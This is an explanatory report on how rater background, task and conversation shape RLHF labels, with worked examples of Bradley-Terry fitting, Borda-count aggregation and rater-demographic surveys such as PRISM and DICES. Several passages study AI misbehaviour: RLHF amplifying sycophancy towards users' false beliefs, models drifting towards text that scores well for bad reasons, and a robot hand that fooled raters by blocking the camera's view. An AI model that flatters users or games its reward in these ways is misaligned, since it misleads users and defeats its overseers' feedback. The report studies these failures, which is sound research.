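# How a rater's background, the task and the conversation shape human feedback to AI systems

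## How human ratings train a model, and the three kinds of context around them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write down in advance what a good output is. For example, no simple program can check whether a letter of condolence is kind, but most people can pick the better of two letters. RLHF turns many such picks into a training signal. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the standard method in 2017, and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

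Raters may be paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users. A rater's choice between two outputs can also depend on what the rater knows, the instructions, the time allowed and what came earlier in the conversation. But the software that learns to imitate the raters usually receives only the text.

### From a comparison to a trained model

RLHF normally starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. A model that has only been pretrained to predict the next word across a huge body of text follows instructions badly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows one such model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Developers therefore first train the model on written examples of good answers.

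Raters then compare answers. One or more models produce two answers to the same prompt, and a rater says which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a current source. The rater's choice between the two becomes a preference label.

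The label doesn't record why the rater picked an answer. A rater could choose the Ramaphosa answer because it is correct, because it states its limits, or because it is longer. The label often omits the strength of the preference too. Lambert describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which raters used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The developers reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers before training on it.

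The next step is to fit a reward model to the labels. This is usually a language model whose final, word-predicting layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices they rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, for a prompt x, as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

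where r(x,A) is the score of answer A. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, e to the power of −1 is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap counts. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own.

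Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to work out scores from raters' choices. Each label for A pushes the gap up and each label for B pushes it down, with a larger push when the label is more surprising. At a gap of 1, a label for A pushes with a force of 0.27 and a label for B with a force of 0.73. If raters chose A in 73 comparisons out of 100, those pushes cancel and the gap settles at 1. The formula allows for chance but has no term for the circumstances of a rating, so the gap would be the same whether all hundred raters were wavering between the answers or 73 of them would always choose A and the other 27 would always choose B.

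Finally, the developers train the original model against the reward model. The model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers, so a limited number of human judgements can steer training on any number of outputs. But the model may drift towards text that scores well for bad reasons. Liu and colleagues write the usual objective as the average score minus a penalty that grows as the model's answers move away from those it gave at the start. Without this penalty, language models often end up writing nonsense, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

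Developers differ in how much new human feedback they collect for this process. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset, while *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, used an existing open reward model and collected no new labels.

### Personal, task and conversational context

Fitting a model with the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a rater tends to choose the better answer and errs at random. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) dispute this assumption. A Boltzmann distribution, in this use, gives each option a probability that rises exponentially with its reward, and with two options it reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. Lindner and El-Assady argue that a realistic model of human feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic.

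Lindner and El-Assady called feedback personal because it varies with the rater's personality and prior knowledge. A conscientious user may grade the same behaviour differently from a careless one, and an expert can judge situations that a novice cannot. They called it contextual because it depends on the setting, including when and where the interaction happens and the surrounding social and cultural norms. They called it dynamic because it changes over time as people learn and their energy and motivation rise and fall. They also conceded that researchers still use the simple theory because it keeps learning tractable, and that a more realistic one would probably make reinforcement learning harder.

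In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Metz, Lindner and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and sorted the context of human feedback into three kinds. Personal context is the rater's background. Task context is the activity the interaction is based on, such as writing text or doing household chores. Utterance context is what immediately surrounds a piece of feedback in a longer exchange. They wrote that current RLHF often fails to model any of these appropriately.

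This report adapts two of these terms to ratings of AI outputs. It uses "conversational context" as a plainer name for utterance context, meaning what was said before and around the output. It also broadens "task context". Metz and colleagues use that term for what the AI has to do, and treat the rater's screen and answer options separately, as properties of the interface. Here it also covers the rater's task, meaning the question, criteria, format and time allowed. The user's request and the rater's instructions can change independently.

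A made-up medical case illustrates all three kinds of context. A woman with high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Answer A tells her in three plain sentences that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, that paracetamol is usually a better first choice, and that a pharmacist can advise her. Answer B takes a page to explain what anti-inflammatory drugs do to the kidneys, list the blood pressure medicines they interact with, and discuss doses.

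A doctor might notice that A leaves out interactions and choose B, while a patient might choose A because she can act on it. These differences come from personal context, which doesn't always favour the longer answer. If B contained a wrong dose, the doctor would be more likely than the patient to catch it, though a doctor at the end of a night shift might miss it.

The same doctor may choose differently when the task changes. A doctor who picks B when asked which answer is more complete may well pick A when asked which one to hand to a patient. With only thirty seconds per comparison, the doctor has no time to check the doses. The task given to the AI matters too, because B would be the better answer if the request had been to brief a nurse.

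The conversation can reverse the choice again. Suppose the woman had mentioned five messages earlier that she has kidney disease. A's failure to mention the kidneys would then be a serious omission, and a doctor who had been willing to give A to a patient would no longer do so. A rater who skipped the earlier messages would have no reason to change their choice.

The categories overlap. Lindner and El-Assady suggest that a doctor might evaluate information from an AI system more carefully than the average user of a smartphone assistant. They give this as an example of context, though they classify expertise as personal. Both descriptions fit, because a doctor has medical knowledge everywhere but may be more cautious at the clinic than at home. So if a study finds that doctors and patients prefer different answers, that finding alone doesn't show whether knowledge, professional norms or the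 setting produced the difference.

Neither paper tests how much any of this matters in practice. Lindner and El-Assady pose 18 research questions, including which aspects of the setting affect the interaction and whether any measurable personality factor clearly affects feedback. Metz and colleagues build their framework from existing literature and call for experiments on people with varied backgrounds and tasks.

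They also give a reason to expect modest effects in ordinary RLHF, where raters usually compare answers. They think outside circumstances affect a comparison less than a rating of one answer alone, because the other answer provides a point of reference. They also expect culture to affect gestures and free speech more than simple scores or choices. The argument is plausible for some influences, such as one rater being a harsher marker than another, since a harsh marker can still rank two answers correctly. It is much weaker for the ibuprofen case, where doctor and patient see the same pair but disagree about what makes an answer good. Only measurement can show how common such cases are.

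### What goes into a label and what goes into the reward model

Casper and colleagues set out the difference between the usual account of feedback and a fuller one in two short equations. The usual account is

$$y = f(H, x, \epsilon)$$

where y is the feedback, H is a single human with consistent desires, x is the example (one or more outputs) and ε is random noise. Whatever the human and the example do not explain goes into the noise, including differences between one rater and another. That is a lot to call noise. Casper and colleagues cite three RLHF projects in which raters agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Two people choosing between two answers by tossing coins would agree half the time.

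Their fuller account, in simplified notation, is

$$y = f(v(x), H_j, c)$$

Here H_j is one person drawn from a varied population, and c is the context in which that person gives feedback. The term v(x) is what the rater can see of the example, which may be less than all of it. In one experiment described by Casper and colleagues, people judged a robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, because the two looked alike on the screen. This version has no noise term, and some of the variation that term covered now has a named source.

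A companion equation describes where the examples come from. The person who writes the prompt also has a context, and may not be the person who rates the answers. Lambert lists this as an open question for data collection, because people who judge replies to their own messages may reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

Metz and colleagues divide the context that Casper and colleagues write as a single c into three parts, which together they call the feedback state. The first describes the human, including their knowledge and exhaustion. The second describes the interface, including the information it displays and the responses it allows. The third describes the AI system, because people adjust their feedback to the behaviour they have been watching. They propose recording these details with each judgement and turning them into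 a "context encoding". Developers could then feed the encoding to the reward model, or train separate reward models for different groups of users.

Standard practice does neither. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper introducing its InstructGPT models, the reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a paper on testing reward models, describes the usual input as a start marker, the prompt, an end marker, the response and another end marker, in that order. The reward model computes the score from its internal state at the final marker. In a longer conversation, the prompt normally includes the earlier messages.

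Part of the context therefore reaches the reward model. In the ibuprofen case, the input contains the woman's question, any mention she made of kidney disease, the answer to be scored, and whatever her messages reveal about the AI's task. It does not contain the rater's profession, beliefs or tiredness, the question on the rater's screen, the guidelines, the time limit or the items the rater judged just before. It also does not show whether the rater read the earlier messages. The rival answer is absent too, because the reward model scores each answer separately and the two scores are combined only in the Bradley-Terry formula during training.

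Context can be left out of a reward model's input because it is too long. *Z-Reward* (2026), a paper on scoring AI-generated images, describes raters who work from an illustrated guide with 15 sample images for each of five score levels on each of four criteria. The samples alone would take about 307,000 tokens, the small units a model reads, which the paper describes as too long to give to a reward model. The raters also compare images made from the same prompt and adjust scores by half a point, whereas the reward model receives one image at a time.

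Hidden context is anything that affects the rater's judgement but is not given to the reward model. It still influences the model's scores because it affected the labels the model was trained on. Theorists have proved that a reward model fitted to such labels ranks outputs much as a particular voting rule would.

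## What a reward model learns when context is left out

A reward model gives each answer one score, even when one rater values the answer highly and another sees no value in it. Training combines these values into a single number, and developers rarely choose how. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies the rule that the standard method follows.

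### Utility that depends on something hidden

The utility u(a, z) measures how much a rater values option a, such as one possible answer to a prompt, given the hidden context z. In each comparison, z takes a random value, and the rater picks the option with the higher utility under that value, or tosses a coin if the two are equal. The probability that a label favours a over b, written p(a, b), is then the share of circumstances in which a is better, with ties counting as half.

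The variable z can represent any hidden influence, from the rater's identity to the criterion in the instructions, and even random error. If an independent random error is added to the utility of each option, the result is a standard model of noisy choice. The model therefore represents carelessness and deep disagreement in the same way.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks an option by how often, on average, it beats the other options. In symbols,

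$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where |𝒜| is the number of options and an option's comparison with itself counts as one half. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters compare every pair equally often and supply unlimited labels, Bradley-Terry fitting scores a above b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

This happens because labels push scores up or down, and fitting stops when the pushes on every option cancel. An option's predicted win rates, summed over all its opponents, then equal the sum of its actual win rates. The formula predicts a higher average win rate for an option with a higher score, so the option that won more often on average must have the higher score. Fitting matches each option's average win rate but can still get individual pairs wrong.

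The Borda count of an option a is the share of all the options that a beats on utility, averaged over the values of z. This count depends only on rank, so the answer a rater likes best gains the same amount from that rater whether it is slightly or vastly better than the rest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, it was either double the number or zero, with equal chance. Every option's average utility therefore equalled its number, so an option at 0.9 should rank near the top. But its Borda count is 0.5, no higher than that of an option at 0.4, because its utility is zero half the time. Standard fitting produced scores that closely followed the Borda count rather than the average utility.

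### Information about student grants

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else. The following numbers are made up to fit this example.

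| | 80% of raters | 20% of raters | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant information | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Other content | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

On average, the grant information is worth more than twice as much as the other content, but 80% of the labels favour the other content. The formula reproduces that share only if the other content scores ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher, so training steers the chatbot away from mentioning grants. The labels would be the same if the grant information were worth 1,000 to the poorer students instead of 10.

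Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the score is for. Siththaranjan and colleagues concede that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. An average also requires a common scale, on which one student's 10 is worth ten times another student's 1, and comparisons don't provide one. The objection to the Borda count is strongest where other evidence shows that the stakes differ, as when one group cannot otherwise afford college.

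The problem persists even when raters are inconsistent. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) gave each person their own Bradley-Terry noise. In their example, 70% of people mildly prefer an option, by a utility gap of 1, and the other 30% strongly oppose it. That majority chooses the option 73% of the time, so it wins about 51% of all comparisons even if the opponents never choose it. The fitted score therefore favours the option however much the opponents stand to lose. They also found that if utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and the feature differences between answers follow a normal distribution, fitting recovers an average of people's weights in which those who waver count for more than those who are sure.

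### How a third answer can change which one comes first

With two options, the Borda count and a majority vote pick the same winner, but with three they can differ. If 60% of raters rank answer A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A, then A wins the majority vote but B wins the Borda count.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
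| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B, but B has the higher average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. A fitted Bradley-Terry model therefore scores B about 0.31 higher than A. With that gap, the model predicts that raters will choose B over A 58% of the time, but only 40% of them do.

If C is removed, A leads B by 0.41, even though no rater has changed their mind about either answer. The ranking depends on which answers developers show raters and how often. If developers draw both answers in each pair independently at random, A moves ahead of B once C makes up less than a fifth of the draws. A developer who adds a weak model to the pool that generates answers could therefore change how the good answers rank.

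Because of the same averaging, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40% and their favourite, A, comes first. Scholars of voting have long known that the Borda count has this weakness, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF has it too.

They also constructed a case in which the Borda count and average utility favor different answers, even though the majority in every pair picks the answer with the higher average utility. Answer A is worth 6 on average, B 2.8 and C 2, but the Borda count ranks B first, with 0.60 to A's 0.57.

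These examples assume that training can give each answer whatever score best fits the labels. A real reward model may be trained on only one pair of answers to a given prompt, and has to generalise from features that many answers share, such as length or tone. In that case, the theorem shows which way the scores are likely to lean, but not how closely a particular reward model will match the theorem's result.

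### What comparisons can and cannot reveal

Hidden context can make an option's utility on one occasion differ from its average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if these differences are independent across options and follow the same distribution, the fitted scores still rank options by average utility, except with some unusual distributions. Raters who skim might meet these conditions if their errors are random and about equally large for every answer. The grant example breaks both conditions. The distributions differ, because the value of the grant information is either 8 above its average or 2 below it, while the value of the other content stays within 1 of its average. The differences are also not independent, because the two values move together.

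Outside such cases, no method is guaranteed to recover average utility from comparisons. An example with two options proves this. Suppose everyone values A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B averages 1 and is the better choice. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B averages −1 and is the worse choice. Exactly half the people in each population prefer B, so the two populations produce identical labels. Any method must therefore return the same ranking for both, and that ranking will be wrong for one of them, even with unlimited data.

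The noise in people's choices offers a possible way out. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the more a person prefers one response to another, the more consistently they choose it. A developer who asked the same person the same question often enough could therefore measure how strongly they felt. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked what information remains when each person follows the formula but gives only one label.

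The paper's answer rests on a population built so that every pair of answers splits evenly. The numbers here follow that construction. About 20% of people value answer A at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The noise is set so that people pick the answer they prefer 99% of the time when the two values differ by 1, and 62% of the time when they differ by 0.1. A's few strong supporters and many mild opponents then cancel exactly. A is worth about 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but every comparison comes out at 50%. With a long list of answers, any method can only pick A by chance, and will nearly always pick wrong.

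Gölz and colleagues call the resulting loss distortion. It is the best average utility that any model could achieve, divided by the average utility that the trained model does achieve, in the worst case. For utilities between 0 and 1 and noise parameter β (a higher β means more consistent choices), no method using one label per person can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

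when there are many options. At β = 5, the value behind the example above, this is about 2.5.

Standard RLHF can do worse than that limit. When nothing restricts how far the model may move from its starting point, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to β, roughly twice the unavoidable amount. When the model's movement is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when a third answer dominates the comparisons, because fitting then sets the scores of A and B mainly by how each fares against that answer rather than against each other. If the starting model almost never writes the third answer, training has to choose between A and B using scores that barely reflect how the two compare. If developers don't choose the two answers in each pair independently, the worst-case distortion has no upper bound.

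These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how close ordinary training comes to them. They also leave open how large RLHF's distortion is when the compared answers come from the starting model itself, a setup that would rule out the mismatch behind the exponential result.

An average can also hide who bears the loss. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) divided raters into groups and compared how well a shared model serves a group with how well a model trained for that group alone would. They proved a lower bound on the shortfall that rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population falls. They call this an impossibility result, but it is partly a matter of definition, since even a fair compromise between people who want different things would leave each side short of its ideal. The relationship between the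 shortfall and a group's size is more informative.

A test with simulated raters shows the effect of leaving out context. GPT-4 imitated two groups of users, and a single reward model was trained on their pooled labels. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the model's accuracy for the smaller group was worse than chance.

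### Random error and persistent shift

The same logic applies to temporary states such as tiredness. Suppose two answers differ only in length. Rested raters usually prefer the shorter one, choosing the longer one 40% of the time. Tired raters, who may take length as a sign of thoroughness, choose the longer one 70% of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, the longer answer wins 55% of them, and the reward model scores it 0.20 higher.

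Collecting more labels makes this worse in one sense, because the reward model becomes more likely to learn to reward length. With 100 labels, chance could easily push the 55% below half, but with 10,000 it almost certainly won't.

Raters who sometimes click at random have a different effect. If a fifth of all labels from rested raters were coin tosses, the longer answer would win 42% of the time instead of 40%. The score gap would shrink, but the shorter answer would still come first, because random labels move every preference towards an even split but can't reverse it. If some raters favour longer answers and others favour shorter ones equally strongly, their biases cancel out as labels accumulate. Tiredness in this example shifts preferences in only one direction, so its effect doesn't cancel out.

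Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the general formula. If raters without the disturbance choose an answer with probability p₀, a fraction f of labels comes from raters in a changed state, and that state shifts their choices by δ, the pooled probability is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

Here that is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, and the expected shift doesn't depend on whether raters influence one another or share working conditions. Shared conditions do make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

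Measuring agreement between raters may not reveal the problem, because raters who are tired in the same way may agree with one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their account as a hypothesis about RLHF and use illustrative numbers. Most of the evidence they cite on strained workers comes from content moderation.

### How training amplifies a bias in the labels

A score gap of 0.20 sounds minor. Its effect depends on how hard the developers then train the model against the reward model. The usual objective, with its penalty for moving away from the starting model, has an exact solution. Ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

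$$e^{\text{score gap} / \lambda}$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model writes the long and the short answer equally often. With λ at 0.1, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and the trained model writes the long answer 88% of the time. With λ at 0.05 the figure is 98%. A 55–45 split among raters has become something close to a rule, and 60% of the rested raters preferred the short answer all along.

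In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that, for any behaviour an answer either shows or doesn't, training makes the behaviour more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(score/λ) among the starting model's answers. Roughly, the behaviour spreads if it is overrepresented among the answers that score well. Training cannot amplify a behaviour that the starting model never shows. Because the exponential gives very high scores much more weight, under strong optimisation a few exceptionally high-scoring answers can determine whether a behaviour becomes more or less common, even if the behaviour scores poorly on average.

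The same holds for a simpler method called best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If half of all answers are long and the reward model always scores long answers higher than short ones, picking the highest-scoring of four yields a long answer 94% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues applied this to prompts in which the user states a false belief. When optimisation is gentle, sycophancy grows if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct them. This depends on the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing answer in pairs with one answer of each kind, so agreement can win a majority in most pairs and still score lower on average. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 5% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds is negative and the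 correcting answers score higher on average.

They then measured how often reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistake. For each prompt, they generated 64 such answers and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. So optimisation strengthens whichever tendency the scores already have. However, the experiment began with finished reward models and didn't trace their preferences back to particular raters.

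Here the user's belief is in the prompt, so the reward model receives it, but the model isn't told whether the rater shares that belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person is sure to share the misconception. They did not test this, but their conjecture makes Lambert's open question about people who rate replies to their own messages more specific.

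### Could a better noise model absorb all this?

The problems in the examples so far could be blamed on the Bradley-Terry formula rather than on RLHF itself. The formula is a crude description of human choice. Statisticians have better ones, and the survey by Liu and colleagues describes several. A common one gives each rater a reliability, a positive number that multiplies the score gap before it enters the formula. Raters with high reliability then follow the scores closely, while those with low reliability choose almost at random. Later versions let reliability vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background.

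Multiplying the score gap between two answers by a rater's reliability can account for carelessness but not disagreement, because a positive multiplier changes the size of the gap but not which answer is ahead. Rested raters choose the longer answer 40% of the time and tired raters choose it 70% of the time, and no pair of positive reliabilities can produce both figures from one score gap. If the model allowed negative reliabilities, it could fit the grant data only by treating the low-income students as people who consistently choose the worse option.

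Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range indicates to the developer that something hidden affects how people judge that answer, as it did in their experiment with mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels. But the range doesn't identify the hidden factor, and its middle can still be in the wrong place. For example, the version that fits a bell curve to each answer can reproduce an 80% preference for the other content only by giving that content a higher mean than the grant information.

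Aouad and colleagues replace the standard fitting rule with a sign estimator, which finds scores that agree with as many labels as possible and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. They proved that it recovers the order of average utilities if people differ symmetrically, meaning that each departure from the average is as common as its opposite. In a simulation that used digital copies of real users and did not assume symmetry, the estimator ranked 8% of pairs against the population's average preference, compared with 12% under standard fitting. It also gets the order right in the example with three answers, because A, B, C agrees with the most labels. It does not correct the grant example, because the students' preferences are far from symmetric and, with only two options, the estimator ranks the one the 80% prefer first.

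Whether a method succeeds depends on the information in the data. In the proof with two populations, both produce identical labels, so a method can pick the right answer for one of them only by assuming something about how people differ. If that assumption is wrong, fitting a more flexible model won't reveal the error. The defence is much stronger when developers record who gave each label, or when and under what instructions. Chakraborty and colleagues recovered their two simulated groups from the pattern of each rater's choices, without being told who belonged to which. Gölz and colleagues note that their lower bound covers every method only when each person gives a single label. With two or more labels per person, a sufficiently elaborate method might use the links between one person's answers to find the option that a minority badly needs.

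Even with a record of context, developers must still decide how to use it. Liu and colleagues argue that the central difficulty is deciding what to estimate, whether an average, a subgroup's preference, an individual's or a compromise. A developer who knew which labels came from tired raters would probably discount them and keep the 40%. But if the developer also discounted the 20% of grant labels because they differ from everyone else's, that would remove the students for whom the information matters most.

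## Surveys comparing raters of different backgrounds

In the grant example, training steers the chatbot away from what the poorer students need, and nothing in the labels shows who gave them. Several research teams have built datasets that record raters' details, usually including age, gender, ethnicity and country, and sometimes politics. Researchers can use these datasets to check whether personal context changes ratings of AI outputs, and by how much.

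A rater's background can shape a dataset in two ways. People may judge the same output differently, as when a poorer student values a paragraph about Pell Grants more than a richer student does. They may also start different conversations, as when the poorer student is more likely to ask about financial aid. The reward model's input includes the topic, but some people's topics may be rare in the training data. Differences in judgement come from hidden context, meaning facts about the rater that are missing from that input. To measure these differences, researchers have to give people the same outputs or assign outputs to them at random.

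Research on differences in judgement began before chatbots were common, with studies of the people who label social media posts for toxicity filters. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that more conservative participants, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely than others to call anti-Black posts toxic but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Whether these raters were more lenient or more severe than others therefore depended on the type of post.

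### The same outputs, rated by different people

*DICES Dataset* (2023), by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, applied this approach to the safety of chatbot conversations. Many people rate each conversation, and the dataset records the distribution of their votes by ethnicity, age and gender. If 70% of one group and 30% of another judge a reply unsafe, the distributions show that split, whereas a majority vote would give only the larger group's verdict. The ratings cover harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy, according to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024).

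Because everyone rates from the same set of conversations, DICES can isolate differences in judgement. The large number of ratings per conversation also helps, since with only three raters nobody can tell a difference between groups from a difference between individuals. But DICES raters judge safety, while most reward models learn from preferences between two acceptable answers.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked about more qualities but had fewer people rate each output. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five outputs, drawn at random from a pool of about 1,760, and said how far they agreed that each was toxic, stereotypically biased, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings, with about three people rating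 each output. Topic cannot explain any difference between groups, because everyone's outputs came from the same pool.

The analysis used ordinal regression, a method for ratings that have an order but no fixed distance between steps. It estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant, and it allows for some individuals consistently giving higher ratings than others. The results are odds ratios. The odds ratio for men compared with women is 0.82, so if a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that an output is toxic (odds of 1 to 1), a comparable man has odds of 0.82 to 1, or a 45% chance.

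In this result, the odds are 18% lower for men, which Ali and colleagues describe as men rating responses "18% less toxic". This does not mean that men's scores were 18% lower or that men called 18% fewer outputs toxic. The table converts every statistically significant result in the same way.

| Quality rated | Groups compared | Odds ratio | Chance of agreeing, if the comparison group's is 50% |
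|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men with women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men with women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives with liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives with liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Sensitivity | Black with White raters | 1.58 | 61% |
| Emotional awareness | Black with White raters | 1.44 | 59% |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60 with 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

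For the regression, the researchers collapsed the five-point ratings into three points (disagree, neutral and agree). The abstract gives 27.9% as the political difference in emotional awareness, but that figure is for sensitivity. The regression table gives 27.1% for emotional awareness.

Black raters gave higher ratings than White raters for sensitivity and emotional awareness, but almost identical ratings for toxicity and bias. Men gave lower ratings than women for the two bad qualities and about the same ratings for the three good ones. A habit of agreeing with every statement, or of avoiding high scores, would not produce this pattern. Ali and colleagues link the higher scores from Black raters to research suggesting that Black Americans pay closer attention to emotional nuance. That could explain why the groups differ, but not why Black raters' scores were higher, since a more attentive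 rater could just as easily give lower scores.

Only seven of the regression's 70 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce three or four at the usual 5% threshold. Some of the seven are strong enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, including the ethnic difference in sensitivity ratings and the gender difference in bias ratings. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. The result for age does not show a trend, because people over 60 rated helpfulness much as the youngest group did.

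The material was also unusual, since every prompt concerned gender and many were hostile. Every answer came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a small, old model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. One prompt asked, in cruder words, why women are so annoying, and the model replied that women are a blessing, caring and nurturing. Readers may disagree about whether that reply is kind or a stereotype. Such material is well suited to revealing differences between men's and women's ratings, but it can't show whether the same differences would appear for travel advice or computer code from a current model.

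### People who choose their own topics

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the crowdworking site Prolific in late 2023. They included about 300 people from the United Kingdom and 300 from the United States, each group roughly matching its country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants described their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. Nearly 1,400 of them then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models about whatever they liked.

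Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two answers per turn. To vary the topics, the researchers asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about something important to their values and two about something controversial in their community. Few other datasets link ratings to such detailed profiles. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of models personalised for individual users, still relies on this one.

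Background did affect what people asked. The researchers sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether identity predicted each one, accounting for the type of conversation. Of the resulting coefficients, 11% were significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance alone. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

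People of different backgrounds still raised many of the same topics. When Kirk and colleagues grouped messages that were nearly the same, 84% of the groups came from at least as wide a mix of people as random sampling would be expected to give. For example, fourteen people opened a conversation with "Does God exist?", and half were religious.

Preferences between models also varied with where participants came from. Relative to the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among Americans, and Mistral 7B rose seven among participants from Africa. But these figures reflect both how participants judged answers and what they talked about. If one group asks more about controversial subjects, it will favour models that handle controversy well, even if every group would score any given answer the same. The open model Zephyr 7B ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects,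 but not in those where participants could talk about anything. Rankings from small samples were also unstable, and almost any of the top ten models could come first in a random sample of 100 people.

Another exercise tested what would happen if only some participants chose the model for everyone. The American sample as a whole tended to be less satisfied if 100 men picked it than if 100 people from the full sample did. If 100 White people picked it, average satisfaction across the sample appeared slightly higher, but non-White participants were worse off. Even the best model won only 45% of the contests it appeared in. Kirk and colleagues point out that such results could come from different preferences or different conversations, and that the exercise can't separate the two.

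In 40 cases in PRISM, two or more people happened to send exactly the same message and receive exactly the same answer. Their scores differed by 35 points on average, out of a possible 99. In another 44 cases, one person received identical answers from two or more models, and the scores that person gave them differed by only 6 points on average. People therefore judge the same text differently, and inconsistent use of the slider explains little of the difference.

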